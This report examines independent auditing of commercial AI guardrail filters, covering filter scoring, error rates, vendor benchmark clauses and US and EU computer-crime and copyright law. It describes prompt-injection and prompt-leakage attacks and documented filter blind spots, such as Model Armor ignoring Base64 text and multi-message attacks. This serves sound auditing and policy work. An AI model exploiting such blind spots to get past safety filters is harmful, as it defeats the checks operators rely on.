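# Independent auditing of commercial AI guardrail products and the legal obstacles to it

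## What is a guardrail product, and what makes an audit of it independent?

A guardrail product is a filter that a company sells or hosts separately from the AI model it protects. It checks what people send to the model, what the model writes back, or both, and flags, blocks or edits whatever it classifies as harmful or hostile. A bank with a chatbot on its website might buy the language model from one company and the filter from another. Cloud providers, AI laboratories and computer-security firms offer these filters. A buyer who wants to know how often a filter is wrong relies mostly on the seller's own figures. The alternative is an independent audit, a test whose scope, method and publication the seller does not control.

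### The path of one message

Suppose a customer tells the bank's chatbot to forget its instructions and read out the previous caller's details. Before the model receives the message, the application passes it to the filter, which is itself a machine-learning classifier and returns a score for each problem it checks for. In *Example configurations, results, and scores*, part of the manual for a filter from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a sample message is scored on a scale from 0 to 1. It gets 0.6 for jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safety rules) and 0.2 for prompt leakage (extracting the hidden instructions that the operator gave it).

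The filter flags an item if its score is above a threshold. AWS lets the customer choose the threshold. The bank's filter flags the message at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.7.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the usual sequence after that. If the filter flags the input, the application returns a stock message and discards the call to the model. If the input passes, the model writes its reply and the filter checks it. If the filter flags the reply, the application returns another stock message or the filter masks the offending part, such as an account number. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the same sequence for Google's filter. Google recommends separate settings for the two checks because attacks arrive in the input, while leaks and harmful text appear in the output.

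A test can give misleading results if it ignores some details of this path. Lakera, a security firm now owned by Check Point, offers a Detect mode that lets customers monitor the filter without blocking anyone. The "flagged" field is always false in this mode, so a tester who read only that field would conclude that the filter misses every attack. In Lakera's Enforce mode, a single detector is enough to flag a message, so false alarms increase as a customer turns on more detectors. Five detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, and whose errors are independent, would together flag almost 5%. A flag on a reply also does not prove that the model misbehaved. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free filter, warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing the user asked for.

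### The main kinds, and who sells them

Harmful-content filters screen for hate, violence, sexual material, self-harm and similar subjects. OpenAI's moderation service scores text in thirteen such categories. Amazon includes a content filter in Bedrock Guardrails, and Google includes one in Model Armor. Microsoft calls its version Content Safety and now markets it, with other controls, as Foundry Safety.

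Prompt-injection detectors look for hostile instructions on any subject. These instructions may come from the user, or from an email or document that the model reads for a user who doesn't know they are there. Examples include Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Lakera Guard, which Check Point (2026) now sells as Check Point AI Guardrails.

Personal-data filters find and mask details such as names and card numbers. Amazon's check covers 31 types of personal data, according to AWS's *Concepts*, and returns the position of each item so that the application can hide it. OpenAI released its own filter, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026, as Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reported. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it.

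Agent-action checks are newer. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an email or edit a file. Microsoft offers, in preview, one scan of the tool call an agent proposes and another of the tool's response. Amazon introduced an interface that lets developers run different checks at each step of an agent's work (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). It returns scores and leaves all blocking to the application. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a startup whose software checks every agent action against the customer's rules. If an action breaks them, the software blocks it or shuts down the agent.

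Checks on an AI agent's actions are hard to test because the same action can be right or wrong depending on the job. A threatening sentence is threatening in most settings, but whether an agent should delete a database record depends on what the customer allows. A tester has to know the customer's rules before calling the guardrail's verdict wrong, and public collections of harmful sentences don't help much with that.

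The names of these products change quickly because large security companies have been buying the specialist firms that make them. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI ($650 million), Cisco's of Robust Intelligence (an estimated $500 million), Check Point's of Lakera (about $300 million), CrowdStrike's of Pangea ($260 million) and F5's of CalypsoAI ($180 million). Fortinet bought Virtue AI in August 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). In November CrowdStrike announced plans to buy Fiddler AI, which makes a set of prompt and output filters called Centor, and Dreadnode, which runs simulated attacks on agents (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). F5 agreed in December to buy Zenity and expects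 to close the deal by April 2027. A published test of "Lakera Guard" therefore concerns a product now sold under another name, possibly with different models.

### Error rates and thresholds

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial content filters, calls the first error over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech, and the second under-moderation, which leaves people exposed to abuse.

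The rates have different denominators, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages are attacks, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 alarms are correct, and an employee who reviewed them by hand would read ten or eleven harmless messages for every attack.

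In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are attacks, then

share of alarms that are right = (*p* × catch rate) ÷ (*p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate).

The value of *p* depends on the customer's traffic, and a test set rarely reproduces it. Hartmann and colleagues balanced their datasets between hateful and harmless text, which is reasonable for measuring error rates. But on a balanced million messages, the filter in the example would raise 475,000 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% to a customer for whom more than nine in ten alarms will be false. Accuracy is no better a guide, because the filter classifies 99.0% of the original million messages correctly, while a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

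The example's error rates also favour the filter. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three open-weight filters over 13 public datasets and measured average false positive rates of 6% to 10% and false negative rates of 46% to 59%. If the filter in the example had the rates of one of these, 7% and 46%, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be correct. However, the datasets are heavily weighted towards attacks, and the researchers, who work at Microsoft, warn that benchmark scores may be a poor guide to performance on live traffic.

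Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example. The catch rates and false positive rates in the other two rows are invented to show the direction of the change.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
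| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |

Which row is best depends on what a missed attack costs compared with a blocked customer. Google Cloud suggests that its most sensitive setting may suit high-stakes categories such as prompt injection and advises against it for general content. Testers can sidestep the choice with a measure called AUC, which summarises how well a filter separates harmful from harmless items across all thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues found that AUC scores tended to be higher than accuracy, and they suspect that badly placed thresholds caused some of the errors. (The two measures are not on the same scale, so this is only a hint.)

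The names of the settings don't reliably show how strict they are. Google's "High" produces the fewest flags, whereas the highest setting on Lakera's L1 to L4 scale is the strictest. Microsoft says its "Low" level flags everything from low severity upwards, so it flags the most content, yet Microsoft labels it "Least restrictive". An audit that reports a result "on high" is nearly useless unless it also explains what the setting does.

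### What a tester can see

With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read verdicts but cannot see the model, its training data or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Hartmann and colleagues had only this access to the five services, but it was enough to measure error rates, compare products and find the groups and phrasings that each filter handled badly. A tester can also estimate which words raise a score by varying the input and comparing the results, though for two of the services that analysis took two weeks of continuous requests.

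Black-box access varies in quality. Faulkner and colleagues point out that commercial filters often return only a verdict. From verdicts alone, a tester can measure just one point on the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms for each setting the vendor offers. Numerical scores would let the tester plot the whole curve from a single run.

A tester with access to the weights can also run the filter on a private machine without rate limits, keep the version fixed so that others can repeat the work, and use the model's internals to search for inputs that get past it. But it is hard to tell from the weights what data the filter was trained on. A tester needs that data to rule out contamination, the overlap between training data and test data that inflates a score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the model's training data only in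 general terms, so an outsider cannot check it for overlap with a public test set.

Documents can be used to learn other things, such as what the vendor means by "harassment" or which weaknesses it already knows about. Google Cloud states that Model Armor checks each message separately, without using earlier messages in the conversation, and that it does not decode text in Base64, a common way of writing data as ordinary characters. A tester could discover both limits by experiment, at some expense, but one who knows them in advance can focus on how much they matter.

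None of this shows how the filter performs on a particular customer's traffic, which privacy promises may prevent anyone from reading. Faulkner and colleagues tried to work around this with a second model that judges whether each of the filter's verdicts is correct. This did up to 25 percentage points better than assuming every verdict is correct, but the gain varied sharply across filters and datasets.

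### Who pays, who sets the scope, who publishes

An auditor with good access to a product may still not be independent. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish independent audits from internal audits and from those a company commissions, because independent auditors work without the company's interference. One can apply this distinction by asking who pays for the test, who sets its scope, and who controls publication.

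Payment is probably the weakest evidence of the three. A test funded by the vendor can still be honest and count as independent if the vendor has given up control of the scope and the report. A tester the vendor has not paid may have other interests, for example as a competitor. Payment matters mainly because a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A tester owned by the vendor has a stronger reason. If CrowdStrike completes both of its purchases, it will own both the Centor filters and Dreadnode's attack service, so a Dreadnode test of Centor will be an in-house test.

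A vendor that controls the scope of an audit can make the report misleading even if every figure in it is true. For example, a vendor that chose the inputs for a test of Model Armor could leave out encoded text and attacks spread over several messages. Scope also determines what the auditor examines. Google Cloud tells customers that its infrastructure undergoes regular independent audits for certifications such as ISO 27001, but those audits concern the security of the company's systems and don't measure how many attacks Model Armor misses. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Lakera Guard* (2025) is a Level 1 entry, which means it rests on a self-assessment questionnaire about cloud-security controls. A hurried buyer could mistake the certifications or the listing for evidence of how well the products detect attacks.

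Vendor control over publication is the hardest failure of independence to detect, because the public sees the flattering results and can't tell how many others were suppressed. A contract can give a vendor the power to veto results even from testers it has never paid or met.

### Why an evaluation of the model is not enough

A filter makes its own errors, and an evaluation of the model alone cannot detect some of them, such as blocking a harmless question. The filter also changes on its own schedule. AWS updates the models inside its guardrails automatically, and Check Point updates its guardrails daily. Amazon's guardrails work with any text or image model, so two companies may use the same filter with models that differ in how safely they respond.

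A buyer also can't work out the combined failure rate of a model and its filter by multiplying their published failure rates. Suppose the model alone would comply with 100 of 1,000 attacks and the filter alone would miss 50. If the two fail independently, about 5 attacks would get past both, but if they fail on the same attacks, the number could be as high as 50. Someone has to test them together to find the actual number, and test the filter separately to learn which of the two is stopping the attacks.

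The buyer's configuration can also make the guardrail in use differ from the one an evaluator tested. In Microsoft's system, a guardrail that a customer assigns to an agent completely overrides the one on the underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of a model whose guardrail sets violence detection to High, and an agent on that model whose guardrail sets it to Low and does not check tool calls. An evaluator who tested the model with its guardrail on would test a threshold the agent does not use, and would learn nothing about the agent's unscanned tool calls.

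## Do vendors' contracts allow outside tests and their publication?

AWS and Google Cloud let customers test their services and publish the results, subject to conditions. Microsoft sets conditions only for customers who sell a competing product. Some smaller AI companies ban testing altogether. A benchmark clause is a contract term that bans, restricts or sets conditions on comparative tests or the publication of their results. A business that signs one in the United States should probably assume that a court would enforce it, although few rulings deal with such clauses directly.

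### What the large cloud providers allow

Section 1.8 of the AWS service terms, updated on 11 May (AWS, 2026), allows customers to run benchmarks, comparative tests or evaluations of AWS services, including its guardrails, or to let someone else run them. In return, any published result must include everything needed to repeat the test, and AWS must receive the same information. AWS may also test the customer's own products and publish the results, even if the terms of those products forbid it.

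The duty to share details applies when a customer performs a test as well as when it publishes one, so a customer who keeps the results private still seems to owe AWS the details.

AWS's right to test in return matters most to rival vendors. If a startup bans benchmarks of its own filter but publishes a comparison with Amazon's, it has agreed that AWS may test its filter and publish the results. In a post carried by Hacklines, a blogger who is not a lawyer asks whether this is like copyleft, a kind of software licence that requires people who build on free software to share their own work on the same terms.

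Different rules apply to anything AWS labels as a beta or a preview. Under sections 2.3 and 2.5, customers may use what they observe about it only for their own internal evaluation and must treat even its existence as confidential. Vendors often release new features as previews first, so customers may initially be unable to publish tests of the newest kinds of check.

Google Cloud has a similar rule in section 7 of its service-specific terms, and the version dated 22 December 2025 has the same wording. A customer may test privately without conditions. To publish the results, the customer must include everything needed to repeat the test, and must let Google test the customer's publicly available products and publish the results of those tests.

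Google imposes two restrictions that AWS does not. Without Google's written consent, a customer can't test or publish on behalf of a "hyperscale public cloud provider", a very large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The customer also "may not permit a third party to" run the tests or publish the results.

The ban on third parties seriously hinders independent audits. A university can open its own Google Cloud account and test Model Armor as a customer. But the bank from the earlier example can't invite the university to test the filter on the bank's account, which has the bank's settings and traffic. If the bank shared its settings, the university could copy them into its own account, but it would still lack the traffic.

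It is also unclear whether a testing firm that the bank hires counts as a third party or as the bank itself. Section 3 of Google Cloud's terms lets customers authorise agents and subcontractors to use software that they install on their own systems. Section 7 has no such wording for tests of Google's hosted services, so a cautious lawyer would ask Google first.

Microsoft's general terms, *For Online Services*, cover Azure, the cloud platform through which it sells its filters. Their "Competitive Benchmarking" section applies only to customers who offer a product that competes with a Microsoft service, not to a university, a journalist or a bank. By using the service, a competing customer waives any ban on benchmarks in its own terms. If it publishes a test, it must, on request, give Microsoft access to its product and the information needed to repeat the test. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes*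 (2026), which covers the twelve months to 15 November, lists no change to the section.

A tester who isn't a competitor still has to follow Microsoft's acceptable use policy, and several of its bans could apply to parts of an audit. Customers may not use data extraction methods on a service, try to discover its underlying algorithms or get around its API limits, or intentionally evade the restrictions in a "metaprompt" (the operator's hidden instructions).

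Sending attacks to a filter and counting how many it blocks probably breaks none of these rules. Varying the inputs to find out which words raise a score, as Hartmann and colleagues did, comes closer to discovering an algorithm. Testing a filter together with its model is riskier still, because a successful attack on the hidden instructions deliberately evades the restrictions they set.

Microsoft may suspend a customer who breaks the policy, though it promises to limit the suspension to what is reasonably necessary and usually to give notice. Microsoft also promises to defend customers against copyright claims over its AI's output, but this does not cover output that a customer, including a tester, obtained by evading a content filter.

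These rules can change in the middle of an audit. According to SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, Microsoft added a ban on using a service "to replicate product functionality" in May 2026. Microsoft described another update in June as a clarification, but SAMexpert counted three entirely new prohibitions in it. A customer with a fixed-term subscription keeps its original terms until renewal. A pay-as-you-go Azure customer renews after every billing period, so a team that tests for six months may need to check the terms six times.

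### Bans, and a contract that doesn't mention benchmarks

Mindgard sells software that tests a customer's AI models for security weaknesses. Its *End User License Agreement* (2026), updated on 9 March, forbids customers to test the software itself for vulnerabilities (section 2.5(b)), to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking" (2.5(d)), or to help anyone else do either. The software is not a filter, but its terms are a clear example of a total ban, and they affect anyone who wants to use such a tool in an audit.

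Mindgard classifies a breach of these rules as irremediable, so the customer can't prevent termination by correcting it. Section 8.1 sets no limit on what the customer may have to pay for a breach, while section 8.3 caps Mindgard's own liability, with a few exceptions, at one year's fees. Mindgard would have to prove a loss to collect anything, and an honest test may not cause one that a court would recognise. Even so, a university's lawyers might well refuse to accept these terms.

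Section 6.1 makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether the software's results are fit for the customer's purposes. A customer might do that by planting known weaknesses in a model and counting how many the software finds. This closely resembles benchmarking, a term that is not in the contract's list of definitions.

Vendors' contracts can also restrict publication. Mindgard owns the results its software produces and treats them as confidential (sections 1.1(i) and 3.1), and the customer may use them only for internal business purposes (2.2). If the bank used Mindgard's software to measure how many attacks get past a Google filter and reach the bank's chatbot, Mindgard's terms would bar it from publishing the figures, even though Google's terms would allow it.

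Guide Labs makes AI models that it calls "interpretable and auditable". Its *Beta Services Agreement* (5 May 2026) grants access only for testing and evaluation, yet section 2.2(iii) forbids all the adversarial attacks described in a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These include jailbreaks and prompt injection. If a filter vendor adopted the same wording, testers could measure how often the filter flags harmless messages but not how many attacks it misses.

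Section 4 of the Guide Labs agreement bars users from sharing the system's output with anyone else. It also makes Guide Labs the owner of everything users submit, so a tester would give up the rights to the test set. The restriction on output continues after the agreement ends, but the agreement's ban on attacks does not.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, does not expressly ban testing, comparison or benchmarking in the use restrictions of its *Terms of Service* (8 July 2024). Those restrictions, in section 2.3, forbid copying, reselling and reverse engineering, among other things. Section 8 gives customers ownership of the AI's output, which presumably includes a filter's verdicts.

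This silence isn't necessarily permission. Section 2.1 limits use to the customer's "internal business operations", a phrase that doesn't fit a published audit well. Section 2.6 lets Gray Swan suspend an account if it reasonably determines that its services are under threat or attack, and a large batch of attack prompts could look like an attack. Customers must also follow a separate acceptable use policy. Section 2.4 lets Gray Swan itself compile performance statistics from customers' use and publish them. An outside tester who wants to publish would be wise to get written permission.

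### One test under four contracts

Suppose a university team wants to measure how well a filter catches prompt injection. The team plans to send 2,000 attacks and 2,000 harmless messages, first from its own account and then through the bank's, to compare the default settings with the bank's. It wants to publish the filter's error rates alongside a rival's, but hold back any attacks that still work until the vendor has fixed the problem.

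The table gives what seems the most natural reading of each contract. The last row assumes that a filter vendor has copied Mindgard's terms.

| Terms | Test from the university's account | Test through the bank's account | Publish the error rates | Hold back working attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes | Yes, if the bank agrees | Yes, with everything needed to repeat the test | Probably not |
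| Google Cloud | Yes | No | Yes, on similar conditions | Probably not |
| Microsoft | Yes, within the acceptable use policy | Probably, by way of the bank's chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| Mindgard | No | No | No | Does not arise |

AWS's terms allow most of the plan, but in return the bank, as the account holder, agrees that AWS may test the bank's own products and publish the results. A bank might not want that for its chatbot or mobile app. The university probably has no product that AWS would want to test.

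Under Google Cloud's terms, the team loses the part of the study that would be most useful to the bank. The bank could run and publish that part itself, but then the university would no longer control the test, and readers would have to trust the bank's work.

Microsoft lets an Azure customer give third parties access only in connection with an application the customer has built. The team could therefore reach the filter by sending messages to the bank's chatbot, as the bank's customers do. A direct connection to the filter on the bank's account would be harder to justify. With the chatbot, though, the team may not be able to tell whether the filter or the model refused a request.

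The plan to hold back working attacks conflicts with the replication rules. AWS and Google both require a published test to include all the information needed to repeat it, and for a measurement on 2,000 attacks, that includes the attacks. The team could ask the vendor to agree to a delay, or publish only after the fixes, but neither company's benchmark clause provides for this. The same rule is also a problem if the bank wants to publish error rates measured on real customers' messages, because privacy law and the bank's own promises may prevent it from releasing the messages. Publishing a test set could also make the next audit less reliable, because products may have been trained on it by then.

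### Can a vendor enforce a ban?

Benchmark clauses go back to a dispute about databases. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a set of tests on which Oracle's database did badly. By the usual account, Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison complained to DeWitt's department and wanted him fired. Oracle then added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmarks without its permission. Other database companies adopted similar terms, and people in the industry still call them DeWitt clauses.

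A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a researcher who has never accepted a vendor's terms can't break them. The vendor might still sue her for persuading one of its customers to break them. Someone who clicks "I agree" usually makes a contract, and US courts ordinarily enforce standard terms between businesses even if nobody read them.

An appeal to free speech is unlikely to help a tester who promised not to publish much. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised a source anonymity and then named him. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not exempt them from the ordinary law on enforcing promises. A vendor would argue that the same reasoning applies to the tester.

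In *New York v. Network Associates* (2003), the court barred a seller of McAfee antivirus and firewall software from using a deceptive notice about reviews and benchmarks. The notice, which appeared on the company's disks and download page, prohibited customers from publishing reviews or disclosing benchmark results without its approval. The company relied on it when protesting against a 1999 review of its firewall in the magazine *Network World*. New York's attorney general sued, and the court found the notice deceptive because it presented the bans as "rules and regulations", which could make customers think that the law itself forbade reviews. The court did not hold that an honestly worded ban inside a contract would be void, although people often cite the case as a ruling against benchmark clauses.

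*Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) is more worrying for testers. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for computer-aided design software under a licence that banned reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to learn how it works. Baystate, a competitor, reverse engineered the add-on anyway and released a similar product. It argued that federal copyright law, which sometimes permits reverse engineering, overrides such a ban. A majority of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that people can give up the freedom to reverse engineer by contract, even in standard terms that come in the box, and upheld damages of about $3.8 million for breach of contract.

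One judge, Timothy Dyk, dissented on this point, warning that vendors could use non-negotiable terms to take away rights that Congress had given the public. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), another federal appeals court had refused to enforce a ban on reverse engineering that rested on a Louisiana statute. *Bowers* also involved a rival who copied a product, and a court might be more sympathetic to a university that measured one honestly. Still, a vendor could argue that if customers can sign away the right to take a program apart, they can also sign away the right to publish its error rate.

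A vendor with a valid ban may still be unable to stop publication in time. In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued the testing firm NSS Labs to stop it from publishing a comparative test that included CrowdStrike's computer security software. CrowdStrike alleged that NSS had accessed the software improperly and broken its terms. A federal judge in Delaware refused to block the report because CrowdStrike had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and NSS published it that week.

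NSS won the ruling on publication, but the judge did not decide whether it had broken a contract, and the lawsuit went on for two more years until the companies settled in 2019. NSS then acknowledged that its results for CrowdStrike were inaccurate because the testers had not properly enabled the product's prevention features. The case is poor evidence that testers can ignore benchmark clauses, and a university with a small legal budget might have given up much sooner.

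The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that forbid or penalise reviews, performance assessments and similar analyses. It protects individuals who had no meaningful chance to negotiate, so a researcher who opens an account in her own name might qualify, but a bank or university that signs as an organisation probably would not.

Even for an individual, the act may cover only part of an audit. It protects what people publish about a product, so a vendor could still object to how they tested it. It also lets contracts protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A vendor that classifies test results as confidential, as Mindgard does, would presumably rely on that exception, though a court might refuse to read it so broadly that it defeats the act's protection.

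European law comes closer to protecting the test itself. Article 5(3) of the EU's 2009 Software Directive lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a program "observe, study or test" how it works to determine the ideas and principles behind it. They may do so only while doing things the licence already allows, such as running the program. Article 8 voids any contract term to the contrary. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to World Programming, which had studied SAS Institute's software under licence to write a competing program. The court held that SAS Institute could not use its licence to prevent that kind of study.

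This right may not help much in auditing a hosted filter. A customer of Amazon or Google has no copy of the program, because the filter runs on the vendor's computers and the customer only exchanges messages with it. One could argue that the customer is running the program remotely and should have the same right. But the wording comes from a 1991 directive, written when software came on disks, and a vendor could reasonably insist that the right requires having a "copy".

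Mindgard's customers are in a better position because they install the software in their own computing environment (section 2.1 of its agreement). If EU law applied, a customer could plausibly argue that Article 8 voids part of the ban in section 2.5. Mindgard makes an exception where the law requires one, but only for taking software apart to make it work with other software.

A customer who does have a copy would face two more difficulties. The directive protects tests that look for a program's ideas and principles, and someone who counts missed attacks is measuring its quality. A court might accept that the two overlap, since a tester can learn how a filter works from the attacks it misses. The article also doesn't mention publication, so a vendor could try to restrict that separately. (None of these rules settles whether a tester has broken computer-misuse or copyright law, which can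 apply without any contract.)

### Do the vendors' reasons justify a ban?

Vendors have reason to worry about misleading tests. NSS Labs, an experienced testing firm, still got a setting wrong. Filter results are at least as easy to misread, for example the "flagged" field in Lakera's Detect mode.

The AWS rule deals fairly well with misleading tests. If the tester publishes everything needed to repeat the test, the vendor can find the wrong setting and publish a correction. A ban prevents misleading tests but also accurate ones, which leaves buyers with the vendor's own figures. The rule's main weakness is that the correction comes after the misleading result has been publicized. Amazon can withstand a week of bad publicity, but a startup with one product might lose a sale it needed. Giving the vendor a short time to comment before publication would help, but neither AWS's nor Google's benchmark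 clause requires this.

Copying is also a real risk. A rival could send a filter millions of messages, record the verdicts and train its own filter to imitate them. But a contract can forbid copying directly. Microsoft bans customers from replicating product functionality, and Guide Labs (section 2.2(iv)) and Mindgard (2.5(c)) ban them from building a similar product. Mindgard's additional ban on benchmarks is therefore hard to justify as protection against copying. A vendor might reply that auditors and copiers look alike to it, since both send large numbers of odd messages. That is a fair point about millions of messages, but a much weaker one about 4,000, which are probably too few to train a good imitation.

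I find the worry about exposed weaknesses harder to dismiss.

 

A list of attacks that get past a filter helps attackers until the vendor fixes the problem. In this respect, the AWS rule is worse than a ban, because it requires testers to publish details that a responsible tester would withhold.

Microsoft already has a better rule for another service, Azure's Firmware Analysis, which checks the software built into devices for flaws. Customers may publish the results after verifying them independently and following standard practice for coordinated disclosure, which normally means warning the maker first. They must also name the service and add a disclaimer. These terms mostly concern flaws in other companies' products, and Microsoft might be less permissive about its own. But a filter vendor could use much the same wording to let testers publish error rates at once and working attacks after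 a fixed delay.

Most independent auditors, such as universities, have no filter for a vendor to test, so the right to test in return is of little use to either side. It mainly affects competitors, and it favours large ones. AWS can afford to test the product of every startup that publishes a comparison with AWS's filter, and a startup that fears this may decide not to publish. A vendor that wanted more outside scrutiny could drop the condition for testers who sell no competing product, as Microsoft does.

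## Which laws can a tester break, whatever the contract says?

A vendor that thinks a tester has broken its contract can close the account or sue. Computer-crime law is more frightening because it carries prison sentences and, on one reading, makes breaking the contract a crime. US courts have moved away from that reading since 2020, so a tester who sends messages to a filter from her own account is now fairly safe under that law. The laws that still cause the most trouble concern what the test set contains.

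### Unauthorised access in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a federal crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The act covers almost any computer on the internet, including the servers that run a hosted filter. A basic first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the person acted for commercial gain. A company can also sue under the act, usually by showing that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

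The act does not define "authorization". If a vendor's terms of service determine what is authorized, a researcher who breaks a clause against benchmarking is using the vendor's computer without authority, which is a crime as well as a breach of contract.

A group of academics challenged that reading in *Sandvig v. Barr*. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating accounts for fictitious job seekers, which the websites' terms forbade. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington, DC held that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the CFAA's ban on unauthorised access. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the planned study was an audit much like a test of a filter.

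The Supreme Court reached a similar result a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but for a purpose his department forbade. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

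The Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can. A vendor could argue that its terms deny access to the filter to anyone who wants to benchmark it. The argument looks weak because a benchmark clause restricts what customers do with access they already have, as the police department's rules did.

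*hiQ v. LinkedIn* helps testers less than its reputation suggests. hiQ Labs collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the CFAA probably does not apply to pages that anyone can view without logging in, but commercial filters normally require an account. The trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the companies settled with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

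The legal risk rises sharply once a vendor has told a tester to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Facebook users had given the company access through their own accounts, but their permission was not enough. If Google has suspended a university team's account, the team should therefore not continue testing through the bank's account.

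A successful attack can also put a tester at legal risk. If the team asks the bank's chatbot to read out the previous caller's details, and neither the filter nor the model blocks the request, the team obtains a real customer's details from a part of the system it had no right to see. That is close to what *Van Buren* describes as a crime. The act punishes only intentional access, but a team that sent 2,000 attacks would struggle to argue that it didn't want any of them to work. The bank can avoid the problem by filling a test copy of the system with invented customers.

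A vendor can sue even if no prosecutor brings charges. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had criticised hate speech on the platform. The centre had obtained some of its data through another organisation's login. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, partly because X had not shown the kind of technological harm that the CFAA requires. X appealed. A filter vendor whose main loss was bad publicity would face the same difficulty, but the tester would still have to pay for a defence.

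### The Justice Department's promise to security researchers

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. It also told them not to treat a mere breach of terms of service as a crime. The policy's examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which the academics in *Sandvig* had planned to do.

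Under the policy, good-faith research means testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". Researchers must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the results mainly to promote the security or safety of that kind of system or its users.

Whether an audit fits this definition may depend on the filter. A prompt-injection detector is a security product, so a missed attack can fairly naturally be called a security flaw. A hate-speech filter that wrongly flags one dialect more than another is biased, but the bias doesn't help anyone break into a system. Filters for self-harm or weapons advice are harder to classify. The policy mentions "safety" in its condition on how researchers use their results, but not in its description of what they may look for.

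*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, finds the same gap in protection for AI research generally. Security researchers have the Justice Department's policy and, often, promises from companies, while people who study safety or trustworthiness have little comparable protection. The gap shouldn't matter to a tester whose access is clearly authorised, since she needs no protection from a law she hasn't broken. It matters when authorisation is in doubt, and it may matter to a university's lawyers even when authorisation is clear.

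The policy has other limits. It binds only federal prosecutors, so states can still enforce their own computer-crime laws. In 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' social security numbers in the source code of a state website, although the local prosecutor declined to bring charges. A later administration could withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Nor does it stop companies from accusing testers of hacking. As Klyman and colleagues point out, OpenAI did so when the *New York Times* sued it over copyright and relied on the newspaper's own tests of ChatGPT. (OpenAI made the accusation in its defence and did not sue the newspaper under the CFAA.)

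### Section 1201 and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A person can violate it without copying anything. The copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act. Wilful circumvention for profit is also a crime, though non-profit educational institutions are exempt from criminal penalties.

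A filter's software is normally copyrighted, so a tester who breaks the encryption on a downloaded filter to inspect its model takes a clear legal risk. Sending messages to a hosted filter and recording its verdicts is using it as intended and circumvents nothing. If a test message gets past the filter and reaches the model, a vendor could describe the filter as a lock on the model's software, but that claim seems strained because the tester receives a reply, not the software.

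The Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, can grant temporary exemptions every three years. One covers good-faith security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with permission from the owner or operator of the computer. That helps a tester who installs a filter on her own machine. For a hosted filter, the owner or operator is normally the vendor or its cloud provider, and the tester may not be able to get their permission.

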